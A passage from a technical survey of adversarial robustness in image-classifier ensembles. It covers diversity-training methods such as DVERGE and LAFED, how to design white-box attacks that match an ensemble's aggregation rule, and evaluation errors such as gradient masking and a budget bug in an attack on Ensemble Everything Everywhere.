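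A larger distillation budget makes a better copy. When Yang and colleagues raised the budget from 0.03 to 0.07 for two ordinary ResNet-20s, the remaining distance between the layer's responses fell from 1.06 to 0.70. The second network's average loss on the correct label, "ship", rose from 1.73 to 4.74, which corresponds to a probability below 1% for that class. The second network had no part in making these images, so its high loss shows how much two ordinary networks have in common before any diversity training.

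### From a diversity measure to a training loss

The diversity of two members is their average loss on each other's distilled images, measured against the reference label y:

$$d(f_i, f_j) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_i(x'_j, y) + L_j(x'_i, y)\big].$$

Here $L_i$ is member i's cross-entropy, and the average is over random image pairs and layers. If member j also classifies the doctored ship made using member i as "dog", its loss is small and the two members share that weakness. Otherwise, its loss is large.

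Yang and colleagues train each member to classify the image as a ship, which gives a loss that can't go below zero. They chose this over the more direct method of training each member on its ordinary loss minus a multiple of its diversity from the others, which would train it not to classify the image as a dog. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so under the direct method a member could keep increasing its diversity by pushing the probability of "dog" toward zero, and training might never settle.

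They then dropped the ordinary loss on clean images as well. A distilled ship is a slightly altered ship, so a member that learns to classify it also learns about ships. What remains is the final training loss for member i:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j \ne i} L_i(x'_j,\, y_s),$$

where $y_s$ is the source label. (The two images are drawn independently, so on CIFAR-10 about one pair in ten belongs to the same class, and the distilled image then has no wrong class to suggest.)

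Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train all the members in the ordinary way on clean images, so that they have useful features to distill.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, choose one layer at random for distillation. ResNet-20 offers 20 candidates.
3. For each batch of reference images, draw a random batch of source images and make a set of distilled images on every member.
4. Go round the members in turn. Each takes one gradient step on the distilled images made on all the others, with the source labels.

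The members keep changing, so DVERGE has to make new distilled images for every batch. Training three members took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, only an hour less than adversarial training. GAL took 7.5 hours and ADP took 2. Skipping the first step and training from random weights gave slightly worse results, though still better than those of ADP and GAL.

### Whose adversarial examples

DVERGE trains each ensemble member only on adversarial examples that target the other members, whereas adversarial training uses attacks on the model being trained. A DVERGE member can therefore reach a low loss by relying on non-robust features that the other members don't use.

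Suppose the data contain three non-robust patterns. Each predicts the label well, and each member relies on a different one. An adversarial image made to fool one member reverses that member's pattern but leaves the other two unchanged, so the other members classify it correctly. The training loss is then close to zero, even though every member is as easy to fool as before.

Like DVERGE, ensemble adversarial training, which Kariyappa and Qureshi tested alongside GAL, uses attacks made on other networks. But it trains one model to have different vulnerabilities from networks that stay fixed, while DVERGE trains all the members at once, so the vulnerabilities of each pair have to remain different as both members change.

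Each distilled image comes from a single member, so in the example with three patterns, no training image reverses A and B together. An attacker who has all the weights can reverse both. If the patterns lie on different pixels, the attacker can reverse all three within the same per-pixel limit needed to reverse one, as in the earlier case of linear members that each use a third of the image. Nothing in DVERGE's loss discourages this.

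### Low transfer, low white-box accuracy

To measure transfer between members, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that every member classified correctly. They attacked one member at a time, using 50-step PGD with five random starts at ε = 0.03, and tested the successful adversarial examples on the other members. In a DVERGE ensemble of three ResNet-20s, only 3% to 6% transferred, compared with 60% to 70% in the ADP ensemble. In the GAL ensemble, one pair, the first and second members, had a transfer rate above 80%. This may be because GAL's loss behaves much like an average over pairs, so one pair can stay aligned while the others improve.

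They then attacked the ensembles' averaged probabilities. For the black-box tests, they made 30 adversarial versions of each image, one for each combination of three surrogate ensembles (with three, five and eight members), two loss functions and five attack runs. The runs covered three kinds of attack: PGD with momentum, an attack that randomly resized and padded the image at each step, and one that gave extra weight to gradients passing through the ResNets' skip connections. An image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. The white-box attack was 50-step PGD with five random starts. The table gives the accuracy of the three-member ensembles in percent, with all attacks at ε = 0.03.

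| Ensemble | Clean | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates with the same defense | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | not applicable | 0.0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |

DVERGE outperforms ADP and GAL in both black-box tests and loses less than 3 points of clean accuracy. But its black-box accuracy drops by more than half when the attacker trains surrogates with DVERGE, which requires knowing the method but not the weights.

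At the same budget, at most 6% of the attacks on one member fooled another, while an attack on all three together fooled the ensemble on about 98% of the images it had classified correctly (last column). The members did have different vulnerabilities, but the attacker found perturbations that exploited several of them at once.

Oddly, ADP did slightly better against surrogates trained with ADP than against ordinary ones, and much better at ε = 0.01 (34.7% versus 20.9%). As with Huang and colleagues' ensembles, this may be a sign of gradient masking.

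### Larger ensembles

DVERGE gains from extra members in every one of these tests. Its eight-member ensemble is the one mentioned earlier, with 65.0%, 32.0% and 10.7% accuracy in the three tests at ε = 0.03. GAL goes the other way against ordinary surrogates, from 39.8% with three members to 21.7% with eight. Its clean accuracy rises at the same time, from 88.3% to 92.4%, so the larger GAL ensembles seem to drift back toward ordinary ones. Under white-box attack, though, even GAL improves:

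| Ensemble | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.02 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ADP, 8 members | 12.7 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| GAL, 3 members | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 8 members | 38.8 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 37.4 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 56.5 | 26.3 | 10.7 |

A DVERGE ensemble of three members keeps about 10% accuracy at ε = 0.02, and an ensemble of eight keeps about the same accuracy against perturbations about 1.5 times as large (ε = 0.03). The square-root rule for orthogonal linear members under an L2 limit would predict a factor of 1.63. The similarity may be a coincidence, since these attacks limit the change to each pixel and the two ensembles also had different distillation budgets (0.07 for three members, 0.05 for eight). Still, members that share few attacks but can be fooled together should give an improvement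 of roughly this size.

The figures for the eight-member ADP ensemble can't be valid measures of robustness, because its accuracy was higher under white-box attack than under transfer attack from ordinary surrogates (4.9% versus 0.4% at ε = 0.02, and 2.5% versus 0% at ε = 0.03). Yang and colleagues identified this pattern as a sign of gradient masking. DVERGE did not show it at any budget or ensemble size they tested.

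They also checked that their attacks on DVERGE had run long enough. Raising PGD from 50 to 1,000 steps lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 by at most 1.2 points, and using ten times as many steps on the surrogates lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. They therefore avoided the mistake in ADP's original evaluation. However, convergence only shows that more steps of the same attack won't help, and later attacks of other kinds lowered DVERGE's accuracy further.

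### What Yang and colleagues claimed

Yang and colleagues, who reported the white-box numbers, present DVERGE mainly as a defense against transferred attacks. They describe its white-box robustness as still quite low, which they expect because the method spreads vulnerabilities among the members without removing them. In their view, a system that uses DVERGE needs adversarial training to withstand white-box attacks and ordinary computer security to protect the weights. They add that an attacker can sometimes learn about a model's internals from its outputs alone.

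Conference reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper were divided in the same way. One praised its focus on black-box attacks as the more practical concern, while another found its white-box accuracy very similar to that of the other methods. The second reviewer is plainly right about three-member ensembles at ε = 0.03, where accuracies of 2.2% and 0% are both failures. At ε = 0.01, though, the gap between 37.4% and 9.3% is large. Adversarial training still does far better under white-box attack, and at ε = 0.03 it also beats DVERGE on transferred attacks.

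### Transfer rates that mislead

Yang and colleagues treat low transfer of attacks between members as the way to make an ensemble robust, but some results in their appendix do not fit this account well. The table shows their results at different distillation budgets. "Black-box" is the percent accuracy against attacks made on ordinary surrogates at ε = 0.03, and "white-box" is the percent accuracy under white-box attack at ε = 0.01.

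| Distillation budget | 3 members, black-box | 3 members, white-box | 5 members, black-box | 5 members, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.2 | 22.7 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| 0.05 | 26.6 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 48.9 |
| 0.07 | 53.2 | 40.0 | 66.5 | 42.3 |

In the three-member ensembles, a low transfer rate between members did not ensure high accuracy against ordinary surrogates. With a distillation budget of 0.03, the transfer rate was 8% to 10%, far below ADP's 60% to 70%, but accuracy against ordinary surrogates was only 4.2%. Raising the budget to 0.07 lowered the transfer rate only slightly, to between 3% and 6%, but increased accuracy to 53.2%.

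The strict scoring may partly explain this result, since an ensemble fails on an image if any of the 30 versions succeeds. The surrogates also matter, because an example made on an ensemble of ordinary networks has to fool several of them together and so probably reverses several common patterns at once, whereas an attack on one DVERGE member needs to reverse only the patterns that member uses. Whatever the cause, low transfer between members did not guarantee resistance even to a black-box attack.

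The five-member ensemble trained with a distillation budget of 0.07 resisted attacks from ordinary surrogates better than the one trained at 0.05, with 66.5% accuracy instead of 57.2%, even though attacks still transferred easily between two of its members. Attacks on the second member fooled the fourth 79% of the time, and attacks on the fourth fooled the second 48% of the time. Transfer between most other pairs had fallen. The ensemble's white-box accuracy was lower than that of the one trained at 0.05, at 42.3% instead of 48.9%, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the vulnerable pair was responsible. They have no explanation for why the pair stayed so vulnerable when training directly targeted this kind of transfer, and they leave the question to future work.

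With eight members, too, the larger distillation budget helped in the black-box test but hurt in the white-box test, where raising it from 0.05 to 0.07 cut accuracy from 57.9% to 52.4%. One reviewer objected that this makes the budget hard to choose for a new dataset. With three members, the same increase raised white-box accuracy from 32.3% to 40.0%. For their main results, Yang and colleagues chose the budget that gave the highest diversity and lowest transfer for each ensemble size, so the five-member ensemble in their comparison uses 0.05 and doesn't have the 79% pair.

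In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained four more three-member ensembles, each with a different fixed distillation layer. Adversarial examples transferred less between members when the ensemble was distilled from the deepest layers than from shallow ones, but the ensemble was also weaker.

| Distillation layer | Ordinary surrogates, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| End of first block | 50.7 | 39.3 |
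| End of second block | 50.2 | 36.5 |
| End of third block | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| Output | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| Random (standard DVERGE) | 51.0 | 37.4 |

The reason seems to be that shallow distillation made each member harder to fool on its own. Yang and colleagues found this surprising, and it is in some tension with the idea that the members of a diverse ensemble needn't be robust individually. The ablation of TRS also suggests that individual robustness matters, since smoothing each member helped far more against PGD than misaligning the members' gradients. Some of DVERGE's advantage over GAL may therefore come from more robust members rather than from diversity. Separating the two effects would require testing both the individual members and the ensemble at several budgets.

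### LAFED and the overlap in training data

In DVERGE, each member learns from the distilled images of all the others, so any two members of a large ensemble train on nearly the same images. Two members share one of their two sources in an ensemble of three, and eight of their nine in an ensemble of ten. Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *LAFED* that this overlap limits the members' diversity and therefore the ensemble's robustness.

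To test whether shared training data affects transfer, they trained two networks of the same design, each on half of CIFAR-10, and varied how much the halves overlapped. The more images the networks had in common, the more attacks transferred between them. They also fed pairs of DVERGE training batches through a separately trained network and found that the correlation between its outputs was 0.94 with three ensemble members and 1.0 with ten. Some correlation is unavoidable because all the distilled images in a batch start from the same source pictures.

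LAFED, or Latent Feature Diversification, keeps DVERGE's distilled images but mixes them inside the network. When member i trains, LAFED passes the images from all the other members through its first t layers, with t chosen at random, and blends the responses:

$$F_i^t = \lambda\, f_i^t(x'_j) \;+\; \frac{1-\lambda}{N-2} \sum_{k \ne i,\,j} f_i^t(x'_k).$$

The rest of the network then classifies the blend. LAFED draws the main partner j and the weight λ at random and changes them during training. In an ensemble of five with λ = 0.7, for example, one partner's images contribute 70% of the blend and the other three partners' contribute 10% each. Two members updated on the same source pictures therefore usually receive different mixtures.

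The second change is to train the first member on ordinary labels and each later member with slightly more label smoothing than the one before. Zhuang and colleagues found that this grouped each class's features more tightly in some members than in others, and they count this difference as another kind of diversity.

With three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, LAFED was about as robust as DVERGE to transferred attacks and about as robust as TRS to white-box attacks. It pulled ahead in larger ensembles. With eight members and a perturbation budget (ε) of 0.07, it kept 30.1% accuracy against attacks transferred from ordinary surrogates, compared with 9.5% for DVERGE. Going from three members to five raised its white-box accuracy by 13.0 points at ε = 0.02 and 9.5 points at ε = 0.03. On CIFAR-100, it was ahead even with three members. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it still does poorly against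 white-box attacks at ε = 0.06 and 0.07.

Their experiments also showed that ADP fails when the ensemble has too many members. Its accuracy on clean images fell to 64.9% with ten members and 43.3% with fifteen. ADP rewards the volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-class probabilities. Each CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong classes, so ten or more of these nine-dimensional vectors always span a volume of zero, and the logarithm in ADP's loss is undefined.

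LAFED's white-box scores should be treated with some caution because it uses label smoothing, which Fu and colleagues showed can by itself make a fragile network withstand 20-step PGD. Zhuang and colleagues used 50 steps with five random starts, and they report similar trends under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. That is better evidence than PGD alone, but neither attack was designed specifically for LAFED. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later compared methods after giving each one adversarial training. An ensemble of three LAFED members beat an ensemble of three DVERGE members by less than 2 points under each of four white-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

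Both methods need constant communication between members, because every batch requires new images generated on all of them. *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* (2025) instead chooses each member's weaknesses in advance. It transforms the training data differently for each member to steer them toward different non-robust features, so they can train without communicating.

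## How to attack the combined output

Accuracy under a white-box attack is only an upper bound on an ensemble's robust accuracy, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. Misses are more likely with a diverse ensemble, because training pushes the members' gradients apart and the attacker has to combine them into one direction.

No single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020, and they argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They began each time with plain gradient descent on something close to the full defense, and added complications only when that failed. Their cases and some later ones suggest working in roughly this order:

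1. Write down the aggregation rule the defender deploys, including any preprocessing, randomness and tie-breaking.
2. Choose a differentiable objective that matches the rule, so that a better score means the ensemble is closer to a wrong answer.
3. Remove any calculation that destroys the gradient through rounding.
4. Run PGD with more and more steps until accuracy stops falling.
5. Restart from several random points, and aim at each wrong class in turn.
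6. Add an attack that searches in a different way.
7. Try adversarial examples made on other models, and count an image as correct only if every attack fails on it.
8. Check each adversarial example against the deployed ensemble and the budget, using separate code.

### Gradients that cancel when summed

A small example, which does not come from a published paper, shows why the objective has to match the rule. Take two classes and three linear members. The attacker can change two pixels by u and v, measured as fractions of the budget, so each runs from −1 to 1. A member's margin here is its logit for the true class minus its logit for the wrong class:

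$$m_1 = 5 + 7u, \qquad m_2 = 5 + 7v, \qquad m_3 = 5 - 7u - 7v.$$

On the original image, each member gives the true class a probability of 99.3%. The gradients of the three margins are (7, 0), (0, 7) and (−7, −7), which sum to zero. The table shows the results when the attacker uses the whole budget.

| Change (u, v) | Members' margins | Sum of the members' losses | Average true-class probability | Majority vote |
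|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 5, 5 | 0.02 | 0.99 | Right |
| (1, 1) | 12, 12, −9 | 9.0 | 0.67 | Right |
| (−1, 1) | −2, 12, 5 | 2.1 | 0.70 | Right |
| (−1, −1) | −2, −2, 19 | 4.3 | 0.41 | Wrong |

If the ensemble averages logits, the average margin is 5 for every perturbation, so no attack succeeds. If it takes a majority vote or averages probabilities, the perturbation (−1, −1) causes a misclassification. An evaluator who tested the majority vote by attacking the summed logits would find a gradient of zero everywhere and wrongly report that the ensemble is perfectly robust.

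Maximizing the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses does not solve the problem. The sum is highest at (1, 1), where the attack fools only the third member and the ensemble still classifies the input correctly, so even a perfect search would miss the adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, and they found that many evaluations had used one. The objective fails in this example because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one badly fooled member can add more to the sum than two narrowly fooled ones.

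For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the matching objective is the loss of the average. Write $p_k$ for the probability that member k gives the true class, and $\bar p$ for the mean. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x(-\log \bar p) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x L_k.$$

So this objective also sums the members' gradients, but with weights that change as the attack proceeds. With two classes, the weight on the gradient of member k's margin is proportional to $p_k(1-p_k)$, compared with $1-p_k$ for summed losses and a constant for summed logits. Suppose that partway through an attack the members give the true class probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so the averaged ensemble is exactly on its decision boundary. The three objectives then weight the members as follows.

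| Objective | Member at 0.99 | Member at 0.5 | Member at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed logits | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Summed losses | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| Loss of the averaged probability | 4% | 93% | 4% |

An attack on an ensemble can maximize either the sum of the members' losses or the loss of their averaged prediction. Take one member that is already fooled and gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, and another that is undecided at 0.5. With summed cross-entropy losses, about two thirds of the gradient at the correct-class logits falls on the fooled member, whose probability can drop by only another 0.01. The loss of the average puts nearly all of the gradient on the undecided member, where a small change can change the ensemble's prediction.

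An attack that uses the matching objective can still get stuck. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is zero at the original image because all three members have the same probability there. PGD therefore needs a random start, and only 37.5% of starting points lead to the adversarial example at (−1, −1) when the steps are small. From the others, the attack fools one member and ends in a corner where the ensemble is still right. More steps would not help, because those runs have converged. Five random starts find the adversarial example about 90% of the time, and ten find it about 99% of the time.

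### An objective for a majority vote

A majority vote counts a barely wrong member the same as a confidently wrong one. The attacker gains nothing by pushing a fooled member further, or by pushing one whose vote they don't need. With three members and two classes, the attacker can therefore minimize the sum of the two smallest margins, counting negative margins as zero. This sum reaches zero exactly when at least two members are on or past their boundaries. In the example, the sum is 10 at the original image, 12 at (1, 1), 5 at (−1, 1) and 0 at (−1, −1).

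With more than two classes, the attacker picks one wrong class at a time and measures how far each member is from predicting it. When three members predict three different classes, the defender needs a tie-breaking rule. If that rule returns the first member's prediction, the attacker may not need two votes for any one wrong class.

An attack with a mismatched objective can still break a weak defense. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. On CIFAR-10, one network uses full precision, another uses 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and the last uses 2 bits for both. Rounding to so few values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The released code already handled this by rounding when it computed a prediction and using a smooth approximation when it computed the gradient.

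Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. They tried this objective first because it was simple. They knew it did not match a vote, since the third member might have no confidence in the class the other two chose. The attack cut accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1 with 40 steps. Any perturbation allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so accuracy at the larger budget can't be above 1.5% either.

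The mismatch did not weaken that conclusion because the attack succeeded. If accuracy had stayed at 40%, the result would have been ambiguous, and the next step would have been to design an objective for the vote.

### Reweighting the members' gradients

*MORA* (2022), short for model-reweighing attack, addresses the cancellation. It identifies two reasons why strong general-purpose attacks overestimate the robustness of diverse ensembles. The first is gradient masking. The second is that the members' gradients point in different directions, so adding them up can weaken the attack, even though the attacker may not need to fool every member.

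An attack on an ensemble generally follows a direction of the form

$$g = \sum_k \beta_k\, \nabla_x \ell_k(x),$$

where $\ell_k$ is some loss for member k and $\beta_k$ is the weight on its gradient. A fixed sum gives every member the same weight throughout. *MORA* steers the attack by changing how much each member's gradient counts. The example with two pixels shows what this can achieve against a vote. Equal weights on the three margins give a zero gradient. Dropping the third member leaves a gradient of (7, 7), and following it downhill leads straight to the adversarial example.

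*MORA* tested ensembles trained with ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS under three aggregation rules: averaged probabilities, averaged logits and majority vote. Its attack beat the other white-box attacks, including the standard AutoAttack suite, on every ensemble under every rule, and converged orders of magnitude faster. It reduced most of the defenses to an accuracy at or near 0% at a budget of ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The roughly 10% to 15% accuracy that DVERGE and TRS kept against PGD at the same CIFAR-10 budget is therefore best read as an upper limit. *MORA* found that the robustness of all the recent ensemble defenses it examined had been overestimated, by varying amounts.

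The comparison with AutoAttack matters because many papers use it as their final test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines versions of Auto-PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation and another that uses random search instead of gradients. Its fixed settings make results from different papers comparable, but it does not adapt its objective to an ensemble.

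On some defenses, adding more attacks barely improves on AutoAttack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks, which lowered accuracy on top-ranked CIFAR-10 defenses by less than one percentage point more than AutoAttack did. This doesn't show that AutoAttack is sufficient for a new kind of defense, since the largest gap between AutoAttack and an adaptive attack in this section is about 50 points.

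### Rounding errors in an error-correcting ensemble

Some ensembles fail to give useful gradients because of how their implementation computes the prediction. Verma and Swami's 2019 defense borrows error-correcting codes from telecommunications, where a receiver can recover a message with a few corrupted bits because valid messages differ from each other in many bits. The defense assigns each class a codeword, which is a string of zeros and ones. Each member learns to predict one bit of the codeword, so one member might separate cats, ships and frogs from the other classes, while another separates cats and trucks from the rest. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs.

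An ensemble needs at least four members to give each of ten classes its own codeword, and extra members add redundancy. Because the members learn different tasks, attacks on one should not transfer easily to the others. If the attacker flips only a few outputs, the correct codeword should still be the closest.

Verma and Swami reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray. A classifier has to give these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. Verma and Swami had taken the fall in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy at ε = 0.5 should have fallen to 10% or less.

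The cause was in the code, which passed each member's raw score z through a sigmoid, $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to give an output between 0 and 1. It then took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a score of 18 makes s round to exactly 1. The sigmoid's slope, $s(1-s)$, is then exactly zero, so the attacker gets no gradient from that member, however vulnerable it is.

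Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm when they computed the attack. They also replaced cross-entropy with the hinge loss, which uses the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score. The hinge loss has no exponentials, so large scores do not flatten it. These changes reduced accuracy to below 20%.

They then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and accepted any adversarial example that appeared during the 100 steps instead of checking only the last image. This attack made 45 attempts per image and brought accuracy below 5%. Aiming at one class at a time helps when several wrong classes pull the attack in different directions, which is plausible here because the codewords are far apart by design.

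This does not show that every ensemble built on codes is equally weak. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the architecture and promoted diversity among the members. They report that the result is more robust to adaptive attacks than regular ensembles of convolutional networks, and they examine why earlier implementations had limited robustness. However, regular ensembles are easy to beat under white-box attack, since those in the DVERGE experiments kept no accuracy at ε = 0.03.

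### Combining weak defenses

Before any of these training methods appeared, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) ran the first systematic test of whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, they attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each. Two had parts meant to cover each other's weaknesses, and the third combined three unrelated detectors, which flag suspicious inputs. The attacks fooled every combination on every image they tried, so they compared defenses by the average L2 length of the perturbation needed.

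Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a blurred copy, then flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The two altered copies are supposed to complement each other, because reducing the colors removes small changes to many pixels and blurring removes large changes to a few.

He and colleagues attacked the combination by adding the gradients from the original and blurred versions. The reduced-color version has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the sum and only checked whether each candidate also got past it. On MNIST, the required perturbation rose 23%, from 3.86 for color reduction alone to 4.76 for the combination.

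On CIFAR-10, the perturbation length fell from 0.945 for color reduction alone to 0.601 for the combination. An image that passes the combined check has to produce similar probabilities in all three versions, so it will usually fool the reduced-color version too. The attack on color reduction alone therefore probably missed some shorter perturbations. He et al. conclude only that the combination is at best slightly stronger than its strongest part, which holds whether or not this explanation is correct.

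The next combination, called specialists+1, comes closer to a diverse ensemble. It has one general classifier trained on all the classes and two specialists per class, each trained on only some of the classes. For ten classes, that makes 21 members. If the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree, the system returns their answer with full confidence. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and low agreement signals a possible attack.

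He and colleagues picked a random wrong class and summed the losses of all the members that could choose it, because they wanted all of those members to agree. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, with perturbations averaging 2.50 in length. These were 81% longer than for a single classifier, so the ensemble was meaningfully harder to attack, but He and colleagues still consider the perturbations small.

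The last combination that He and colleagues tested flags a CIFAR-10 image if any of three detectors does. To get past all of them, the attack works against whichever detector currently rates the image most likely to be adversarial. The length of the perturbation needed rose from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18. He and colleagues suggest that transfer between the detectors made the attack easier, and they measured how often an example made to evade one detector also evaded another.

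| Made to evade | Also evades Gong's detector | Also evades Metzen's detector | Also evades Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Transfer can explain why Feinman's detector adds so little, since attacks on the other two detectors nearly always evade it too. It explains less about those two, because only about half of the attacks or fewer transfer to them, yet the joint attack still worked on every image.

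### Random answers

If the aggregation rule also includes randomness, the same image may get different answers on different tries. A single gradient reflects only one random draw, so an attacker should average the gradient over many draws at each step. Averaging the perturbations from many separate attacks is a poor substitute, as Tramèr and colleagues found with another defense, because an average of failed attacks is unlikely to succeed.

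In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) used a game on CIFAR-10 to test a defender that answers each query with a randomly chosen member from an ensemble of up to six networks. The attacker takes one PGD step per round at a budget of 8/255, and has at most 20 rounds to make the defender misclassify an image that every member initially classifies correctly.

The attacker generally won. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this mainly to loss gradients that the networks share despite differences in their training and design. These networks had no diversity training, so an ensemble with misaligned gradients could still do better. The scoring also favors the attacker because a single wrong reply ends the game, whereas a user who repeated the query might get the right answer from another member.

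### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, shows how much an evaluation can miss when a defense uses both randomness and an unusual aggregation rule. Its ensemble members are layers of a single network, with no diversity training between them. The defense makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and gives the whole stack to the network. Small linear classifiers, one for each of several layers, produce logits that the ensemble combines.

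It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which works as follows:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favorite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, sort the layers' scores and keep the third highest.
4. Return the class whose remaining score is highest.

The first two steps stop one very confident layer from dominating, as it can when logits are averaged. The last two require several layers to support a class before it can win. But because of the sorting, each class's score comes from one layer at a time, adjusted by the maxima from the earlier steps. The gradient therefore leaves out most of the other layers and jumps whenever the order changes.

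When an attacker starts from a blank image and pushes it toward a class such as "cat", with no limit on the change, the defense's gradients produce catlike features. Such gradients are common in robust models, so they seemed to be evidence against gradient masking. They show that the attack can make progress over large distances, but they are much weaker evidence about the small neighborhood that the budget allows.

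In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image before building a new attack. They saw large spikes that would trap a gradient method. Holding the defense's random choices constant removed most of the spikes, but a local minimum remained.

The other sign came from a test of the attack itself. The test retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find one for every image, but the original evaluation's attack did so for only 60%.

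Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its public code and attacked it at a budget of 8/255, strengthening the attack in stages. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Made on a version that averages the logits, tried on the real one | 32.6 | 22.2 |
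| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and the hinge loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a separate Auto-PGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The biggest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the adversarial examples. This departs from the advice to match the objective to the deployed rule, but CrossMax blocks the gradient that the matching objective would need. The average uses the same layers and changes smoothly with the image. Zhang and colleagues then tested the adversarial examples on the real defense with CrossMax in place, so the accuracies still measure how the deployed rule performs.

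The Auto-PGD attack came from researchers who had evaluated the defense independently. It starts with three times the permitted budget, then shrinks to twice the budget and finally to the budget, so the early steps can find a promising direction before the limit tightens. It reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Two separately developed attacks agree closely, which makes a lucky result or a coding mistake less likely. However, all the figures come from 100 test images, so an accuracy of 11% has a sampling error of about 3 points.

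### A bug in the attack

Separate checks were especially valuable here because the first version of this reassessment wrongly reported a near-total break. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds. The code kept every pixel within 8/255 of its value at the start of each round, but each new round started from the image the last one had produced, so the total change could exceed 8/255.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the largest pixel change grew from 8/255 in the first round to 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 in the next three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which can overwhelm the picture. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and the accuracies of 11% and 14% come from their corrected version.

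Fort also ran his own attack, within the proper budget, on a stronger version of the defense that uses all 54 layers he had described. He measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This does not contradict the 13.6% for the public version, since both the models and the attacks differed. A figure a little above 20% would still be far below the weaker model's 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

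He also objects that some successful perturbations change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two altered images and asked the audience to choose from a short list of classes. Most agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If that happened often, tests using the usual perturbation budget would count some reasonable answers as errors. But two selected images and a short list of options can't show how often it happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

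Zhang and colleagues now save the final adversarial images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original defense and data. Such a check can compare each saved image with the clean one, which would have exposed the error after the second round.

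## Combining diversity with adversarial training

Against an attacker with full knowledge, the diversity methods described so far keep little accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, while an adversarially trained ensemble of eight models kept 48.9%. Several groups have therefore added diversity training to adversarial training. These combinations should be compared with an ensemble given the same adversarial training alone. For most published combinations, the gain over that baseline is small, unreported or measured with weak attacks.

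### What the training attack should target

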